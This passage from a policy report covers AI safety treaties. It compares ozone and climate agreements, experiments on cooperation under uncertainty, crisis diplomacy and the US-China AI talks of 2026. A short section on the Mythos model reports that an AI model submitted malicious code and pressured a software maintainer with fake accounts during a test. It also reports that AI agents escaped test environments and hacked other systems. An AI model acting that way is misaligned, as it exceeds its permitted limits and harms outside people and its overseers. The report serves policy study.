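The US would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if it had acted alone. The benefits came from preventing skin cancers and cataracts, and the EPA expected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody acted. Forecasts over such a long period are shaky, and Sunstein accepts that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even a small fraction of the estimated benefits would have justified the cost.

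The US therefore had no reason to cheat, and Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma. The US still needed the treaty because other countries would have been producing most of the CFCs by 2100. American cuts alone would have reduced the expected ozone loss by a third in 2050 but by only one percentage point in 2100.

The chemical companies also came to support the treaty. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had spent years casting doubt on the science, but it changed its position in 1986, when it was making good progress on substitutes. CFCs were not especially profitable, and a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed them in secret. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join, because production might otherwise move to those that stayed out.

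Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the leading British producer, was in a weaker position. CFC exports earned Britain a lot of foreign currency, and the British government helped lead the resistance in Europe. The US wanted cuts of 95% and the Europeans wanted a freeze, so they settled on 50% by 1998. Once ICI saw that it could sell substitutes too, European governments began pressing for a complete phase-out, and the members agreed to one in 1990.

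Poorer countries had less to gain. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of its CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use, up to a limit, for ten years, and then required them to halve it over the next ten. Richer members also set up a fund, initially of $400 million, to help developing countries. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions.

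By the mid-2000s, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. It is hard to say how much of the fall the treaty caused. Sunstein cites research by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler showing that many countries cut their CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required, as one would expect of a shallow agreement. But some of them may have cut early because they expected the treaty. European governments had wanted only a freeze, and poorer countries had wanted payment, so the treaty probably made a real difference to both.

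### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required richer countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–12. The balance of costs and benefits was much worse for the US than it had been for ozone. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the protocol would probably cost the US $325 billion, and some influential studies found that the US would lose overall even if every member complied. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, thought the benefits for the world as a whole should exceed the costs, but only if countries made the cuts where they were cheapest.

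Several governments had chosen Kyoto targets that were easy to meet. Russia promised to stay at its 1990 level when its emissions had already fallen 30% below that. Germany promised to cut 8% and had already cut 10%, mainly because East German industry had collapsed. The US would have had to make the most expensive cuts, while China and India had no limits. Before the final negotiations, the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the US never ratified Kyoto. Nordhaus said that countries had left one by one as soon as cutting emissions became costly, and that "there were no penalties for dropping out" (IIASA, *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties*, 2014).

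The Paris Agreement of 2015 got nearly every country to join by letting each set its own target. But their pledges fall short of what the agreement's temperature goal requires, and the agreement doesn't penalize a country that misses its target.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | Low | High for the US, low for several others | Up to each country |
| Substitutes | Nearly ready | Few and expensive | Much cheaper than in 1997 |
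| Trade measures | Restrictions on outsiders | None | None |
| Payments to poorer countries | A fund, initially $400 million | Later pledges of $410 million a year | An initial goal of $100 billion a year |
| Participation | Every UN member | No US, and no limits for China or India | Nearly every country, though the US has left twice |
| Results | CFCs almost gone | Global emissions kept rising | Global emissions still higher than in 2015 |

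Kyoto and Paris were both broad but shallow, which is roughly what Barrett's model predicts for a costly problem involving many countries. Montreal was broad and deep because the cuts were cheap and staying out was expensive. With only one such success, it is hard to separate the effects of these two causes. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, a reply to Sunstein, the lawyer Daniel Magraw adds that far more human activities cause climate change than ozone loss, which makes the treaties hard to compare.

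### Does fear of a disaster bring people together?

Experiments with small groups playing for real money have tested whether people stop free riding when everyone would suffer terribly from crossing a danger line. In a well-known version that Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran in 2008, groups of six played ten rounds. Each player got €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each round. If the group raised €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

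Most groups fell short. Even when the risk was 90%, only about half reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the experiment. At a risk of 10%, giving nothing made sense, since a player who did so could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 for one who gave a fair share. At 90%, a player who gave nothing in a group that failed kept €4 on average, so those groups failed to cooperate even though cooperating would have left their members better off.

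In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked what happens when players don't know where the danger line is. They used groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip earned all ten players €0.05 each. If the group bought too few chips in total, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, though nothing bound them to it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tried narrower ranges of uncertainty. There were ten groups in each condition:

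| Chips needed to avoid disaster | Loss to each player | Groups that made themselves safe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 |

The players coped well with not knowing how bad the disaster would be. But when they did not know where it would begin, even a fairly small range of possible starting points ruined cooperation.

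Suppose the line is known to be 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips. The tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. Nobody can free ride without causing the disaster, so the players face a trust dilemma, which pledges help them solve. With the line at 150, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

Now suppose the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. Adding the usual €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs €1. The ten players together get €2, so the group should buy the chip, but no single player gains by buying it. Uncertainty about the line has turned the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. In this condition the average group pledged 158 chips and bought 77.

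The switch comes where the width of the range times the net cost of one more chip (€0.95) equals the loss from disaster. For a loss of €15, that width is 15.8 chips. This fits the results well, since some groups succeeded with a range of 10 and none did with a range of 20.

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate talks. In 2009 governments agreed that warming should stay below 2°C, then pledged too little to achieve it. The players in their experiment were German students risking small sums. Governments can respond to rivals over many years instead of choosing once, and real negotiators have more time to talk. In another experiment, described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages between players improved the results, although committed free riders ignored them.

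### Making it expensive to stay out

If fear is not enough, members can penalise countries that don't join. Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, such as $25 a ton, and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to push countries into joining, so it does not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making each product.

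Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions, with 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, none joined at any carbon price tested. For the US, joining a club of rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton would cost $8.2 billion a year more than staying out if there were no tariff, but would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off if the tariff were 4%. Part of that gain comes from avoiding other members' tariffs, and a larger part comes from charging tariffs on countries outside the club.

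In the model, a country gains from charging a small tariff on imports, so members benefit when they punish outsiders. This makes their threat more believable than most threats of sanctions. In Barrett's treaty, by contrast, members can punish a free rider only by polluting more, which hurts them too.

A penalty works less well when the club asks for more. With a target carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains. A $50 target required a 5% tariff. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, and with medium tariffs so many refused to join that the average world carbon price was lower than with a $50 target.

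The Montreal Protocol is the best real-world evidence for clubs. In Barrett and Dannenberg's view, its trade restrictions gave every country a reason to join as long as it expected others to. Nordhaus also cites a review by Barrett, which found that few treaties of this kind had persuaded countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and that the few that did had outside penalties.

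One objection to clubs is that Nordhaus assumes outsiders will not retaliate. If they did, members would no longer gain from the tariffs. His plan would also break current trade rules, so he wants governments to amend them first. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack both credibility and legitimacy. The EU's carbon border charge, which took effect in 2026, does not test Nordhaus's plan because it depends on the carbon in particular goods. Nordhaus calculated that such charges would do little to get countries to join.

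### Is AI more like ozone or climate?

AI resembles ozone in having few important producers. Gan cites earlier research showing that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and thinks a pause between two AI powers would meet both conditions. In the FAO example, if there are only two countries, both sign. That example leaves out the fear of being dominated by the other side, so it shows only that free riding need not prevent a deal between the US and China.

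The concentrated supply of AI chips also helps. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which rely on Dutch machines, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory. If these suppliers joined, members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, much as Montreal's members restricted trade. A chip embargo would give outsiders a reason to join and limit the harm they could do. But unlike Nordhaus's tariff, it would cost members money, because their companies would lose sales. It would also have less effect on a country that can make its own chips, so it would work better against smaller countries than against China.

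The economics of AI are much closer to those of climate than to those of ozone. CFCs were a minor product for DuPont, whereas frontier models are the main business of OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot. DuPont could also sell a substitute that did the same job. AI companies could keep selling their existing models under a cap, but nobody has a harmless replacement for the more capable ones they hope to build. A company with unusually good safety methods might gain from strict rules, as DuPont did, but probably only if the rules let it keep developing models.

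The US has some reason to restrain its own AI companies even if no one else acts, since an accident in an American laboratory could kill Americans. But the benefit would not last nearly as long as the benefit of cutting CFCs, because Chinese companies might catch up within about a year if only the US paused. American CFC cuts alone would have protected some of the ozone layer for decades. The benefit of restraining AI is also harder to estimate. The EPA could multiply ozone loss by known rates of skin cancer, but nobody can do the same for AI because there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

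AI also has no agreed threshold for disaster. A treaty can set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors can check compliance, but nobody knows whether disaster begins at that limit, far above it or not at all. The limit would therefore not create the kind of fear that kept the groups with a known threshold cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set their threshold because a political one would not have been credible. With AI, the threshold would also change as methods improved.

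Cooperation may still be possible if the disaster is bad enough. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, players facing a range of 100 to 200 chips would be back in a trust dilemma if each stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15. A government that thought loss of control would destroy the country might therefore support restraint even if it were very unsure where the line was. But by the same formula, the more a country would earn from the next step in AI, the more it gives up through restraint and the less uncertainty it takes to prevent cooperation.

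Climate treaties are a poor model for AI in one important way. Emissions add up, so a small country outside a climate treaty does only a little damage, but a single developer of superintelligence outside an AI treaty might cause a disaster on its own. An AI treaty would therefore need fuller participation than a climate treaty. A country that believed in the danger would have less reason to free ride, because its own project could be the one that destroyed it. The countries most likely to stay out would be those that doubted the danger, and they might also be the least careful.

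### Who has to join, and by when?

Two countries are enough for a hotline or a promise about nuclear weapons, but a cap on training would need the main chip-making countries almost from the start, because otherwise the US and China could not control where new chips went. That adds Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and China would find it very hard to accept Taiwan as a separate party. The US might have to make commitments on behalf of Taiwanese factories, or the companies might have to make them directly.

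Other countries would matter as they came close to the frontier. Suppose the US and China stop, and better methods continue to cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. A country with a tenth of the leading developers' compute could then match their paused models after about 2.1 years, and one with a hundredth after about 4.2 years. This is close to Scher and colleagues' guess of a couple of years. Progress would probably be slower if American and Chinese researchers stopped publishing new methods, but faster if some of them moved to countries outside the treaty, as DuPont worried CFC factories would.

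Two states could therefore make a deal first, but they would have perhaps two years to bring in the countries with large data centres or the money to build them. Montreal's ten-year grace period for poorer countries would be far too long, but the principle of offering easier terms with a fixed end could still be useful. Kyoto, by contrast, set no date for China and India to accept limits.

Montreal's members also tightened their limits in stages. Starting with modest limits on AI could bring in more countries early, but waiting to tighten them is riskier than it was with CFCs. Substitutes made complying with the ozone treaty cheaper over time, whereas progress in AI would make a cap harder to enforce.

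Latecomers would want something in return for joining, as they did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but benefits are hard to divide among many members. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that divide a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can do better by agreeing on 110 each and leaving the third with 80, but the third can then make one of them a better offer, so no division is stable. He therefore prefers a single carbon price for everyone, with exceptions for the poorest countries. A single training cap would have the same advantage over national chip quotas, although the US, with the most chips to leave idle, would probably argue for quotas.

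## Do crises and domestic politics change what political leaders will sign?

The models so far treat each government as a single decision-maker with settled preferences. But individual leaders sign treaties, and they have to satisfy advisers, fend off rivals and, in the United States, persuade voters and the Senate. Leaders also sometimes change their minds, for example after a frightening crisis. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

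### From the missile crisis to the test ban

The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in 1955, President Eisenhower took up the idea in 1957, and both countries suspended testing from late 1958. Talks on a ban stalled over inspection. Monitors in other countries can detect a test in the air, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake, so the US wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Soviet leaders expected the inspectors to spy. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they feared inspectors would discover that the Soviet Union had far fewer usable weapons than it claimed. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of exposure prevents most arms control.

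In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests only, which would need no inspectors. Moscow had just resumed testing and refused, as Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The two leaders had therefore proposed the core of the eventual treaty a year before the Cuban missile crisis.

The Cuban missile crisis changed how Kennedy and Khrushchev saw the nuclear danger. On 27 October 1962 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Neither leader had ordered either event. The next day Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether an intruding plane might be mistaken for a nuclear bomber, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). In the same message he asked to continue discussing nuclear disarmament, according to the Office of the Historian's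 *Editorial Note*. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the crisis left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known", as quoted by the Nuclear Museum.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline first, in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, each side had needed hours to send, decode and translate messages. A direct teleprinter link solved this problem without requiring either side to give up weapons.

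The test ban took longer because fear did not settle the dispute over inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev told Kennedy that a test ban was "a far simpler question" than Cuba, and he accepted two or three inspections a year. The Western governments had come down from about 20 inspections to seven, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, but the two sides got no closer. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and agreed to leave out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow then took less than two weeks to finish the treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

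Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, so he promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground testing continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty reduced the pressure for a full ban, because it ended the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. An AI agreement that dealt only with the most visible harms could similarly reduce the pressure for a broader one.

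It is hard to say how much the Cuban missile crisis contributed to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Moscow refused an atmospheric ban in 1961 and accepted one in 1963, which suggests that the crisis mattered. But by then the Soviet Union had also caught up in atmospheric testing and was quarrelling openly with China. The safest conclusion is that the crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev want an agreement, and they were able to reach one because it still allowed underground tests.

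In terms of the trust dilemma, the crisis may have made each man see the danger as greater and the other as more likely to hold back, since each had just watched the other do so.

### Crises that led nowhere

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear station in April 1986 also produced agreements quickly. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One obliges a state to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how states can ask for help. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects before the accident, so negotiators could build on those.

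Neither convention sets rules for building or running reactors, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remains voluntary. A convention on reactor safety came only in 1994, and it relies mainly on members reviewing one another's reports.

Other crises ended talks or produced very little:

| Crisis | What followed |
|---|---|
| Soviet forces shoot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union, 1960 | Test ban talks collapse for the rest of Eisenhower's presidency |
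| Khrushchev threatens war over Berlin, 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes nuclear tests, and the US follows |
| Cuba, 1962 | The hotline and the partial test ban |
| The Soviet Union invades Afghanistan, 1979 | President Carter gives up on getting the SALT II missile treaty through the Senate |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two conventions on warning and assistance |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Governments fail to agree on stricter binding safety rules and issue a declaration instead |

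The crises of 1960, 1961 and 1979 made each side think worse of the other, while Chernobyl mostly made people think worse of nuclear power. An AI accident that both governments blame on the technology could therefore help an agreement, but one that looks like an attack could end the talks. Cuba does not fit this pattern neatly, because Khrushchev had put the missiles there in secret, yet the way the crisis ended reassured both sides. Fukushima also frightened people about the technology, but the proposed rules could have required expensive work on existing reactors.

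These cases give a little more reason for hope than Tan's view of what an AI accident would change, although governments gave up little in most of the agreements they reached quickly.

### Why a hawk may find peace easier

A president who wants an agreement still has to win public support for it. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, visited Beijing in 1972 with little domestic opposition, and political scientists have since asked whether hawks, who usually favour confrontation, can make peace more easily than doves, who usually favour compromise. The theory is that voters know less than the president about a rival, so when a dove proposes a deal, they can't tell whether the deal is good or the president just likes deals. A hawk's support is better evidence that the deal is good, because hawks dislike deals.

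In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this with survey experiments. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe one, run in 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Participants read about a fictional president in 2027 and a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. The text randomly varied whether the president was a hawk or a dove, and whether he removed troops and cancelled exercises or left things as they were.

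Removing the troops raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dovish president and 12 for a hawkish one. When participants then learned that China had taken advantage, both presidents lost support, the dove more than the hawk. When they learned instead that China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained support, while the dove was still worse off than if he had done nothing. Participants were more confident that the policy was in the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

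The experiment tested how people react to a story about troops, so it does not show that a real president would foresee the reaction and act on it, or that people would react the same way to a limit on AI. The fictional president also made a concession without getting anything in return, which is harder to defend than a treaty that binds both sides. Even the hawk lost support at first, so a president who cared only about approval would have had a reason to do nothing.

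### What a dove has to pay

Presidents also need the Senate, where a treaty requires two-thirds of the votes. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that doves can get treaties through, but at a higher price. In their model, a politician's payoff is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*),

where *m* is the share of national resources that goes to the military, *f* is the rival's share and *g* is how hawkish the politician is. The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the value of being strong relative to the rival.

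Suppose both countries spend 0.2 and a treaty would cut that to 0.1. With a *g* of 0.45 for a dove and 0.8 for a hawk (invented values), the payoffs are:

| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.05 |
| Hawk | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.17 |

A dovish leader gains from the treaty even if the rival cheats, so senators cannot infer from that leader's signature whether the rival can be trusted. A hawkish leader would sign only if the rival was going to comply.

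A dovish president can overcome this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who specialises in defence and knows as much about the rival as the president does. That senator will want something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't restrict. Other senators can still learn from the endorsement, even though they know the president made concessions to get it, because the specialist would have demanded more if the rival was likely to cheat.

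Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of treaties:

| Treaty | President | Senate vote | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 | New submarines and bombers, which the administration largely wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | None | About 4% growth in the defence budget |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Unanimous | Almost nothing |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons |

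Carter nearly got the Senate to approve the SALT II treaty. Senator Sam Nunn, a respected conservative Democrat, wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and Carter offered about 4% on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and after that no amount of defence spending would have persuaded enough senators to trust the Soviets.

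Kreps and colleagues also list 15 arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow since 1945. The Senate eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed, each with at least 87 votes, and four of the six that Democrats signed. With so few treaties, the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant, and the treaties differed, so the case studies are better evidence.

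To get the Senate to ratify an AI treaty, a president might have to offer more money for military AI, which could undo some of the good of a treaty that limited civilian developers. A president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement instead, as Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal, but Trump then withdrew from that deal. Kreps and colleagues find that political polarisation increases the concessions needed for ratification, so more presidents are likely to choose the weaker kind of agreement.

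### Reagan needed Gorbachev

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a good test of the hawk's advantage. Ronald Reagan had attacked arms control for years, yet he signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to five. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) cites polls in which approval of Jimmy Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose sharply when he did the same.

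Reagan's reputation also made him an attractive negotiating partner for the Soviets. In July 1986 Nixon urged the Soviet general secretary, Mikhail Gorbachev, to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for someone softer. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that Americans trusted him.

But Reagan had been just as much of a hawk in 1981, when he first proposed abolishing these missiles, and Moscow had refused. The deal came only after Gorbachev, a dove who wanted to end the arms race, took over in 1985. He was more flexible about inspections than earlier Soviet negotiators, and he replaced Andrei Gromyko, Baruch's opponent in 1946, with a foreign minister who favoured cooperation. Chernobyl may have strengthened his views, since he wrote in 2006 that it had opened his eyes to the dangers of nuclear energy.

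Goldfien concludes that hawks have the advantage in making deals with rivals in democracies, and doves in autocracies. An autocrat has no voters to reassure, so a deal depends on whether he wants one. Senior officials may still be able to remove him, but they know the rival about as well as he does and don't need a hawk to vouch for the deal. Goldfien tests this on the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. Both cases paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove and ended in agreement, so they can show how such a pairing works but not how often it succeeds.

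If Goldfien is right, Xi Jinping's own view of AI matters more than how tough he looks to the Chinese public. Trump's reputation as a hawk may not be enough to secure an agreement. Before Trump met the North Korean ruler Kim Jong Un in 2018, Kreps and colleagues warned in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace* that he might be too hawkish to make the concessions a deal required, and that Democratic voters might oppose a deal simply because it was his. The two men met three times but never agreed on how North Korea would disarm, and a hawk's advantage with voters is of little use if the two governments cannot agree on terms.

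### Did Mythos change anything?

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks and other companies rushed to repair their systems. The US Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks. The episode made vivid the danger of criminals or terrorists getting hold of the most powerful models. In May, while Trump was in Beijing, American and Chinese officials discussed how to prevent that, Lawder reported.

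Given the timing, Mythos probably influenced the agenda, but it does not explain the meeting itself, which Trump and Xi had planned the year before. Bessent instead attributed China's interest to the American lead. By September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was citing fears of catastrophe as the reason AI topped the next summit's agenda.

In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

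So far, governments have mostly reacted by trying to control companies within their reach. In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. That shows concern about what the models can do, but not that the US is more willing to accept limits alongside China. In November it further restricted China's access to chips instead.

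None of these incidents resembled the Cuban missile crisis, when the two leaders with the power to decide spent days fearing a nuclear war. A worse incident might influence leaders more, though not necessarily for the better. If an American-made agent damaged Chinese banks, Beijing might find it hard to believe that nobody had ordered the attack. China's minister of state security was already describing Claude and GPT as potential weapons in September. The US-China incident line could help if the officials at each end believed what they heard.

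### Worried voters, and what pulls the other way

Americans favoured nuclear testing by two to one in July 1961, according to the JFK Library, so Kennedy had to persuade a doubtful public. An American president who wanted to slow AI would start with more public support. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data reports that in a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

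These answers do not show support for an agreement with China, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want the US to stay ahead. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* found that 53% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation with China, up from 40% in 2024. Most of the change came from Democrats and independents, while Republicans still preferred to limit China's rise. Republican voters would therefore have to shift the most to accept an agreement, and a Republican president with a reputation as a hawk should find it easier to persuade them.

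People can also hold an opinion without basing their vote on it. In a Pew survey that Kreps and colleagues cite, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START just before the Senate voted on it. AI is far more familiar to the public than New START was, but people might still know little about the details of an AI treaty.

There is little comparable evidence for China. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. The question was about products, not extinction or the pace of development, and Ipsos's Chinese samples are more urban and better educated than the country's population. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* found that only 17% of Chinese people saw the US as a friend. These figures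 suggest that Xi faces little public pressure to restrain AI, but also that doing so would cause him little political trouble at home.

AI companies have more at stake than most voters and pay closer attention. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was in Beijing during the May summit. By then the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China and Anthropic wants the government to stop such sales, so the industry does not all lobby for the same policies. But a cap on training would hurt both companies' business. Bessent said around the time of the summit that the government did not want to "stifle innovation".

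Elections can delay even a deal that would benefit both countries. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models a hawk who can get better terms after an election, because a hawk's threat to walk away is more believable than a dove's. Voters who look ahead may value that advantage, which gives the hawk a reason to turn down a good deal before the vote. Trump, like Reagan when he signed the INF Treaty, cannot run for president again, so he has less to fear from voters than a first-term president would. But his party still has to fight the 2028 election, and the winner could abandon any agreement the Senate had not approved.

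## What have governments agreed on AI since 2023, and does the record fit the theories?

Governments have made many promises about AI since November 2023, but none of them stops a state from building a more capable system. The promises cover the study of risks, human control of weapons and whom to call in an emergency, which puts them near the hotline end of the range of possible agreements. Governments can have many reasons to accept promises that require them to give up almost nothing, so the record is a weak test of the theories.

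### From Bletchley to New Delhi

These are the main agreements from before the Trump-Xi meetings of 2026:

| Date | Agreement | US support | Chinese support | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Identify shared risks and study them |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | No | Work out when a model's risks become severe |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes | No | Protect human rights and democracy when using AI |
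| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement | Yes | Yes | Humans decide on any use of nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | No | Yes | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| August 2025 | UN resolution on a scientific panel and a dialogue | No vote | No vote | Report on AI and discuss it every year |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI | No | No | Keep humans responsible for AI weapons |
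| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Yes | Yes | Spread the benefits of AI |

At Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together but left each country to choose its own policies. On the second day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

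China also attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, which came closest of all the statements to addressing limits. Its signatories planned to work out thresholds beyond which a model would be too risky without extra precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the statement from that summit contained no thresholds. The Council of Europe convention is the only binding treaty in the table, and it exempts national security.

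When Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons in Lima, Biden did not have to change American policy, because the US, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022. Xi's agreement was a bigger step, because China had not joined them.

At the Paris summit, the US and Britain refused to endorse a statement that about 60 other countries accepted. The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government objected instead that the statement dealt too little with national security and was too vague about how to govern AI in practice.

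The UN resolution created a panel of 40 scientists and an annual meeting of governments, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make rules, but the US still voted against the list of panel members in February 2026, when 117 countries voted for it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The US has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

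China prefers to work through the UN, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. A trailing state has something to gain from global rules that would bind the leading state. But the bodies China has supported so far have no power to bind anyone, so neither Chinese support nor American opposition has required much sacrifice.

### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The first session came four months later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI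 dialogue and said it was part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

During Xi's visit, from 23 to 25 September, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop problems from escalating.

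The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies, and lasted about an hour. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The two governments described these results differently. For September, the American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet that Stan quotes, and the Chinese wording comes from the Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). For November, the American wording comes from Bessent, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

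| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| September: next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| September: channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| November: human control | Humans take part in military decisions, and AI takes no major military action alone | The two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

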